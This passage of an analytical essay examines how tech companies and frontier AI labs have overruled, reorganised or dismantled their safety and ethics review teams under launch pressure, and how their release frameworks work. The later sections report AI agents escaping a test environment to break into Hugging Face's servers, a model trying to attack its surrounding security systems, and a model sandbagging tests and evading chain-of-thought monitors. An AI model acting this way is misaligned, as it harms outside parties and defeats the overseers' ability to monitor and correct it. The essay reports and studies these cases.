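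Responsible Innovation, a separate group led by Jen Gennai, was in charge of upholding Google's AI principles, but its reach was limited. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, two of whom said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included research papers, some cloud business and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

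OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" to catch up. That month Gennai called a meeting of her group and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Google scored its products' readiness for launch in several categories. A product still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety, but Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

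Different standards for different risks can be sensible. No chatbot treats every group of people perfectly, and a company that waited for a fairness score of 100% might never release one. An outsider who doesn't know what the scores measured can't tell whether 80% was reckless. The reason for the change is more troubling, because in Bloomberg's account of the meeting, Gennai linked the lower standard to the pace of releases. Bloomberg mentions no new evidence that bias did less harm than Google had thought.

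Google asked employees to test its chatbot, Bard, before launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February 2023 an employee posted a note in an internal message group pleading with the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that the chatbot's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

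In March two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release of Bard. They believed that, despite its safeguards, Bard could produce false or dangerous statements and was not ready. According to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public later that month and called it an experiment.

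Gennai disputed this account. She told The New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added risks and harms to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google representative told Business Insider that users and commentators widely recognised how cautiously the company had released Bard.

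The two accounts are partly compatible. If reviewers were not supposed to make a recommendation, Gennai had a reason to remove theirs, and her published replies do not deny that she did. She could also have added some risks while making others sound less serious. The main disagreement is over whether her changes made the document more accurate, and nobody outside Google can judge that without seeing both versions.

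Removing the recommendation could matter even if her corrections were right. Leaders who received only a list of risks might not have learned that the two people assigned to assess Bard thought it should wait. They may have heard this another way, since the objections to Bard were known inside Google. But the leaders came from product, research and business and had obvious reasons to want the launch, so they particularly needed to hear a clear objection.

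Google overruled the two reviewers, whichever account is right. The case is also the closest reported instance of conversion, because the pressure to soften their warning reportedly came from the head of their own control function, who had argued three months earlier for compromises to speed up releases. If the reports are accurate, the document her department sent on was more favourable to the launch than the one her reviewers had written.

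That does not prove that she had adopted speed as her goal. In December she may have been passing on a decision senior leaders had already made, and in March she may have believed that a limited release was safe enough. Some Google employees thought that the company had checked its new products enough and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Two members of her group tried to block the launch, so the group as a whole had not adopted that goal. Staff responsible for safety and ethics told Bloomberg that they had been instructed not to get in the way of generative AI products, which suggests that much of the pressure came from above.

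Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up the team and that Gennai had left her post as its head. An anonymous former employee quoted in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* said that Google's compliance office and its trust and safety teams had absorbed it. This counts as dismantling the team, although its former members may have kept reviewing products in their new departments.

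The same former employee said that reviewers used to ask how a model might affect users, but after the move they asked what risk it posed to Google's business. If this is true, it is stronger evidence of capture than the Bard review, because it changed the question every reviewer had to answer. But a reviewer who protects the business will still sometimes want to delay a launch, such as when it could lead to a lawsuit.

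Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and that they inaccurately described how it launches AI products. The source also repeated the allegation that Gennai had edited the Bard review. However, the source may be one of the people who had already spoken to other journalists, so the Fox Business article is not independent confirmation.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

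In March 2023, the month Google launched Bard, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The remaining members lost their jobs in a round of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting about the 2022 reorganisation. In it, a corporate vice president told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressure had not changed. He added that the work would continue in the product teams.

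Before Microsoft dismantled its Ethics and Society team, the team warned that the company's image generator could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. It suggested blocking the use of living artists' names in prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public in some countries without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

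Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. This is a fair objection to headlines that implied Microsoft had abandoned the subject. But the headcount does not show how many of these people could safely object to a launch, because some worked in product teams, where a reviewer is likely to answer to the manager whose launch she is reviewing.

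There is no sign that the Ethics and Society team had come to favour faster deployment. If it had, the executives who wanted speed would have had less reason to cut it, although companies also cut teams simply to save money.

### Meta's Responsible AI team and automated reviews

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to the technology news site The Information. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that these staff would continue to support that work across the company.

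The team was dismantled, but moving its members into the product group could also lead them to favour faster deployment. They might improve products earlier and more effectively there, but they would also share the group's deadlines, managers and successes, as Calder's reviewer did when she joined the planning meetings. No published evidence shows how their judgements changed after the move.

Meta then moved to reduce human review of ordinary product launches. For years its staff had assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might invade users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch.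 The team itself would confirm that it had met them.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine new and complicated issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. One former executive feared that more products would launch faster, with less scrutiny and opposition.

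An automated review is adequate for moving a button on a screen, but it is riskier when the product team does not know what can go wrong. Calder's product managers left hidden instructions in emails off their first list of risks. If they also left them out when answering a questionnaire, the software might never require the 200 staged attacks that exposed the problem. A human reviewer can miss the same risk, and a well-designed questionnaire might include a question about it every time. Which method is better depends on how many serious problems each one catches, and Meta has not published figures that would show this.

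Automating most launch reviews partly dismantles a review function, because it removes reviewers from those launches without anyone having to change their minds. In October 2025 Meta laid off some staff in its risk organisation, saying that automated reviews had reduced the need for their jobs. Whoever chooses the software's questions and thresholds can make approval easier, even though the software itself cannot be persuaded to favour faster deployment as a reviewer can. That choice would affect thousands of launches, without a reviewer having to face product managers over each one.

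### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules?

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist had approved the rules, along with its legal, public policy and engineering staff.

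Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

The published evidence does not fit the idea that Meta overruled its legal, policy or ethics staff, because Reuters reported no objection from them. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team by then, but it still had a chief ethicist and staff whose approval it recorded, so the breakup is at most part of the explanation. The record would look the same if the staff had come to favour faster deployment, if they had rushed through a very long document, or if they had disliked the rules but approved them because they expected to lose the argument.

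They had some reason to expect that. Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious with the chatbots and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The case therefore remains unclassified. A drafting slip is hard to believe, though, because the rules forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had evidently thought about where to set the limit.

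## Why have safety staff left frontier AI labs, and what do their departures show?

Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI dissolved or reorganised five groups that worked on safety, and several people who had led or worked in them resigned and explained why. Some researchers also issued public warnings when they left Anthropic. Most of those who left complained that their company was neglecting safety or moving too fast. Hardly any said that safety staff had come to favour faster deployment, but staff who did favour it would have had little reason to resign.

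### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

The five groups did different jobs, and the first three were not mainly there to check models before release.

| Date | Group | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling future AI far more capable than people | Dissolved it after both leaders left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI | Disbanded it when its leader left |
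| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | Disbanded it after 16 months |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities | Put it under a vice-president of research and safety |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Divided its work by subject, but denies disbanding it |

In 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. In a thread that Lawfare quotes, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed in reply that OpenAI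 had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

Lawfare wrote that the best explanation seemed to be that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further than Leike's complaint, and Leike and Sutskever may have left for different reasons. As a board member, Sutskever had voted to remove Altman the previous November, and that dispute may have contributed to his departure. If Leike was right about the computing power, OpenAI had begun to dismantle the Superalignment team before dissolving it. But the team did long-term research, so dissolving it did not remove a check on the next launch.

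Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 of its staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said only about 16 remained by August. He did not think they had coordinated their departures, and said people were "sort of individually giving up".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI disbanded his team. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. He also said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working for it. This remark comes closer to describing conversion than anything Leike said, because it concerns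 how a job affects a reviewer's own judgement. But Brundage did not say he had kept quiet about a dangerous launch.

OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which some reporters described as Superalignment's successor, in February 2026. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

That same month OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and gave her the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, left the company. His interim replacement, Saachi Jain, had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the merger was the second time in less than two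 years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave two reasons for the merger. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also said, in remarks that Gizmodo repeated, that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and its release cycles had become much shorter.

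Chen's reasons could lead to quite different kinds of review. If safety staff join a project earlier, they can ask for changes while these are still easy to make. But in his remark about coordination, Chen takes the faster releases as given, so safety work has to adapt to them. A safety lead who wants to delay a launch now has to persuade Glaese, an executive who is also responsible for research. Glaese has a background in alignment and may well agree. Gizmodo pointed out that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had used the merger to cut back its safety procedures and release products faster.

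### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to design ways to contain the danger. It was probably the closest of the five groups to a control function in the strict sense.

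OpenAI told The Next Web that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper seem to agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work on biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

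The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. If the specialists still meet and produce a joint assessment of each model, OpenAI has kept the function and moved its staff. If they work separately, they could miss a danger that spans their subjects. At the invented lab Calder, one specialist might decide that the bill-paying agent's skill at writing emails is harmless, and another that its access to bank accounts is harmless, without either considering a fraud that needs both.

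The Next Web makes a fair case for the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may understand the models better. OpenAI also slowed work on a model in August because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so someone there could still slow a project after the reorganisation.

The team's leadership had rarely been stable. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, and later left the role too. Scandinaro then ran the team for only about five months. A new head needs time to learn which warnings managers take seriously and to build enough credibility to delay something, and few of these heads had much.

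The undisputed facts point at least partly to dismantling, and they do not suggest that anyone in Preparedness had changed their mind about launches.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

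Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of improving safeguards as problems appear. According to a Chinese news article about his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he argued that this method inevitably produces periodic failures and that these failures grow as the systems become more powerful.

A lab that keeps launching at the same risk will almost certainly have a serious failure eventually, even if each launch looked acceptable. Suppose that each of the 12 launches Robinson worked on had a 2% chance of a serious failure. This figure is an assumption; he did not give one. If the launches were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. Over 50 such launches, it would be about 64%.

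OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that the risk does not stay the same. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said that AI develops in a continuous series of steps, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It thought it had been too cautious in withholding its early model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses.

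If each launch taught OpenAI enough to cut the risk of the next by a tenth, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches would fall from 21.5% to about 13%. If each model's new abilities instead raised the risk by a tenth, the chance would be about 35%. Even if the risk fell by a tenth with each launch, the expected loss would still grow by 8% each time if the possible damage rose by a fifth. Robinson believed the stakes were rising with the models' abilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

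Robinson's most striking examples came from testing and training rather than launches. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but Robinson wrote that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand. Delaying a release would not have prevented either failure, so a lab also needs people who can stop an experiment.

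Robinson wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He could not recall meeting a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. Companies in such industries can also ignore good questions from their own staff, as happened with the 737 MAX, but they have decades of experience with failures to learn from.

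OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Much of this is compatible with Robinson's account. He accepted that OpenAI adds safeguards, but complained that it relies too much on adding them after something has gone wrong.

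Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that they were always hurrying from one launch to the next and seldom had a chance to consider major changes. He did not accuse them of changing sides, but people in that position could let standards slip without anyone overruling them, much as NASA's engineers did. On 10 September, less than a month before his essay appeared, he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. Readers of the 12 safety reports he oversaw could not have learned from them alone whether he thought his company was being careful enough.

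### Three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Their cases differ from those of staff who chose to leave.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

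OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Achiam, who had left in July, thought there should be limits on safety researchers' freedom to disclose technical secrets. But in a post that appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he wrote that whether OpenAI's drastic response was justified depended crucially on what kind of information the fired researchers had mishandled.

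If the researchers are right, OpenAI partly dismantled its safety staff by removing people who took their duties seriously, but if the company is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about whether its safety teams can object to a launch. In neither account had the researchers come to favour faster deployment.

### Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind

People have also resigned from Anthropic, although it was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents itself as the more cautious company. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned by letter in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. According to Tech Brew (2026), he was worried about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He wrote that he had seen, both in himself and in the company, how hard it is to act on one's values. A reviewer who gives in to such pressures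 for long enough could come to favour faster deployment, but Sharma's letter did not say that he had.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a bigger effect. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic and then decided to leave the industry. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to develop AI that can improve itself. He objected to what the companies were trying to build, so a better launch review would not have addressed his complaint.

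Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply suggests that a senior safety researcher can criticise Anthropic in public while working there, and that his staying doesn't mean he thinks all is well. It doesn't show whether his frankness changes any decisions.

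Much less is public about safety staff at xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Brew included senior figures from xAI among those who left in the week of Sharma's resignation, but a senior person's departure is not in itself a sign of a dispute over safety. Counting resignations is also a poor way to rank the labs, because companies differ in how freely people talk after leaving, and a lab with hardly any safety researchers would have few resignations however it treated safety.

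### What a resignation is evidence of

A safety researcher who resigns because her company ignores her has probably not come to favour faster deployment herself. Her colleagues may have, but she is more likely to know about the arguments she lost than about their private reasons for approving a launch. Resignation statements are therefore better evidence that a company overruled or neglected its safety staff than that the staff came to favour faster deployment.

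An economics researcher who left OpenAI came closest to alleging that staff were being turned into advocates for the company, though the researcher did not work in launch review or another control function. The researcher told colleagues that it was becoming harder to do rigorous analysis without also informally promoting the company, according to TechBriefly (2026). A safety team could face a similar conflict when it writes a report meant to both assess a model and reassure customers.

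Safety staff who stay at a lab are heard from less often than those who leave. Some may think their company is careful enough, and others may stay quiet to protect their jobs or unvested shares, or because they promised confidentiality. In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also gave former staff a reason to keep silent. The public therefore hears most from people who disagreed strongly, could afford to leave and were willing to talk. They can describe their own experience accurately and still give a misleading impression of the whole team.

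An absence of angry resignations at a lab is hard to interpret, because the lab could have a good safety culture or a safety team that wants what the product managers want.

Safety leaders also leave for ordinary reasons. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web. Fidji Simo gave up running its applications business because of a chronic illness, and Brad Lightcap, who had been both finance chief and operating chief, left to start something new. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July. These two add to the list of safety staff who have left, but that list would be fairly long even if safety staff were no unhappier than anyone else.

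To show that safety staff were more likely to leave than other employees, a researcher would need to compare their departure rate with that of similar staff elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, which seems a lot for any department. But he was one of those who left and was estimating from memory, and OpenAI has published no comparable figures for its other departments.

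Reasons for leaving also vary. Tech Brew reports that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She thought users had trusted ChatGPT with unusually candid information and that OpenAI risked following Facebook's path. Her objection was to commercial incentives, not to a model's dangers or the time spent testing it.

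Some readers of Robinson's essay suspected that money had made it easy for him to be principled. According to 凤凰网, one proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should say how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would be useful to know. Selling shares may explain when people leave, but it doesn't make their criticism wrong, and those who stay to collect more shares also have a financial interest.

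### Exit, voice and the people who remain

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the best-known account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He had noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though customers could easily send goods by lorry instead. The customers who cared most about the service switched first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained the loudest.

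The same thing could happen to a safety team. Suppose Calder has seven reviewers who decide by majority vote. Each votes to block a launch if they put the chance of serious harm above their own limit, and the seven limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 20%. If they all put the chance at 6% for a particular launch, four of the seven vote to block it. If the two strictest reviewers resign in protest, only two of the remaining five vote to block the same launch, and it goes ahead.

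The team has moved towards the product managers' position, even though none of the five has changed her mind. It may move further when Calder hires replacements, because cautious candidates who have read the resignation letters may not apply. The people who do apply will probably think Calder is doing a good job or not mind losing arguments.

One departure can also encourage others. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left OpenAI soon after he did, and cited his departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team as reasons to think she could do more good elsewhere. Each departure makes the team lonelier for colleagues who share the person's views, and the team loses that person's knowledge of past launches.

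In Hirschman's account, the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The threat worked because nearly everybody made it at once and the company could not replace them. The safety researchers whom Kokotajlo described as giving up one by one did not have that power.

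Staff who resign publicly can also reach legislators, customers and future recruits, who don't hear internal complaints. Leike's short thread probably drew more attention to Superalignment's computing power than years of internal requests would have. But people who leave soon lose their inside knowledge of the lab. After a year, Leike would no longer have known first-hand which tests OpenAI's newest model had failed.

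Hirschman saw a danger in staying as well. During the Vietnam War, some American officials who doubted the policy kept their jobs and became known as the doubters. Their colleagues listened politely, felt they had considered the other side and carried on with the war. The doubters' objections had little force because everyone could predict them and nobody expected the doubters to resign. Calder's safety lead could end up in that position if she briefly objected to every launch and then signed the approval. Her presence would make each decision look more balanced than it was, even though she had not adopted the goal of speed herself.

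### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning, published an open letter to researchers at frontier labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because safety sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model "easier to ship". He rejected the claim that each lab must win the race because its rivals would be less responsible, and did not expect governments to regulate in time.

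Bengio also said that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could carry on. He recognised it only after ChatGPT made the old belief too hard to keep. Bengio was a university researcher, not a safety reviewer, but his account is one of the few first-hand descriptions of a process that could turn an honest reviewer into a supporter of faster launches.

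The letter is partly an attempt to recruit. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and he wrote that it and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His interest in hiring these researchers does not refute his argument, and it means that at least some of them would have somewhere to work if they left.

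He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Those reasons are stronger for some jobs than for others. A general alignment researcher may be able to do the same work at a nonprofit or a university, if she can get enough computing power there. But when a reviewer who can block a launch leaves, that authority passes to her replacement, and Calder's vote suggests what might happen next.

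Some people who share Bengio's worries have chosen to work from inside. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the company's controlling foundation in September 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports. He also joined its safety and security committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. When he took the post, he warned of a serious risk that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He had left the company years earlier and returned with much more formal power than most employees have. His case supports joining a lab that offers real authority, but it is weaker support for staying in a job that carries only the right to advise.

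Coxon thought many of his former colleagues stayed for a different reason. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, he described "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race will happen and try to do their own part as safely as they can. This is a reasonable response if their work reduces the danger. But it could also keep them in a job where nothing they do affects the pace or the outcome, and they would find it hard to tell which situation they were in.

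Hirschman pointed out that such people may never leave, because the more harm an organisation can do, the more important it seems to have decent people inside it. Each new failure then becomes another reason to stay. To avoid this, a reviewer at Calder could decide in January what would make her resign, and tell a colleague. For example, she might resign if a launch goes ahead after failing one of her conditions. She could also count the decisions her objections have changed. If there are none after two years, her access to the meetings is a poor reason to stay.

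## Have AI labs' own safety rules delayed or stopped releases?

OpenAI's safety rules have delayed one release and stopped another. In August 2026 the company slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and released it about four weeks later. At the end of September it dropped the planned launch of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on safety tests. Neither decision by itself shows who insisted on it. Labs write their own safety frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened parts of theirs as their models became more capable.

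### Who decides on a release

Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks do not make clear who has the final say. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit. It covers abilities that could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical threshold could open a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

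Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has reached a threshold, and can ask for slower tests by human experts. If it has, staff write a second report on how they plan to contain the danger and how well the protections work. The group then recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the protections inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

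OpenAI's advisory group can advise on a release but cannot stop it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it, because the group has no power to "filibuster". Under the Basel guidance for banks, by contrast, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. The advisory group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. This is sensible, but it means reviewers have to consider the launch schedule before they give their views.

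Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they could find out if the chief executive overruled it. OpenAI publishes its reasons for releasing a model, but the framework does not commit it to publishing the group's recommendation.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a release. They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left internal councils to approve plans for dangerous models. Outsiders can't tell from that arrangement what would happen if a council and a senior executive disagreed.

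### The Astra delay

OpenAI's decisions about Astra came only weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the two events led to overlapping pauses.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused some training of models meant for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
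| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned training run and many Astra tasks |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, to selected organisations first |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating. It acted on a suspicion, as a cautious reviewer would want. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay the release of its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

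OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. That is a demanding target, since stopping a training run once took two and a half hours, by Robinson's account.

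Read strictly, the framework may have required OpenAI to do more. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the controls and that the remaining work met them. But in April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. So OpenAI was working out the standard in the same weeks when Astra had to meet it.

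Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented the company's evidence that the model was ready. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the delay may have improved the monitoring and security more than the model.

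OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes that OpenAI's monitors read. When told to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. This made one of the safeguards that justified the release less reliable. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that finding no failures in the alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. A safety team that cared only about a smooth launch would have had little reason to publish any of this, although the warning would have been more useful before 3 September.

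The release came with restrictions too. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and ordinary subscribers got access a few days after the first organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. So OpenAI was willing to inconvenience some paying customers, but the whole delay from the first announcement to the release was 27 days.

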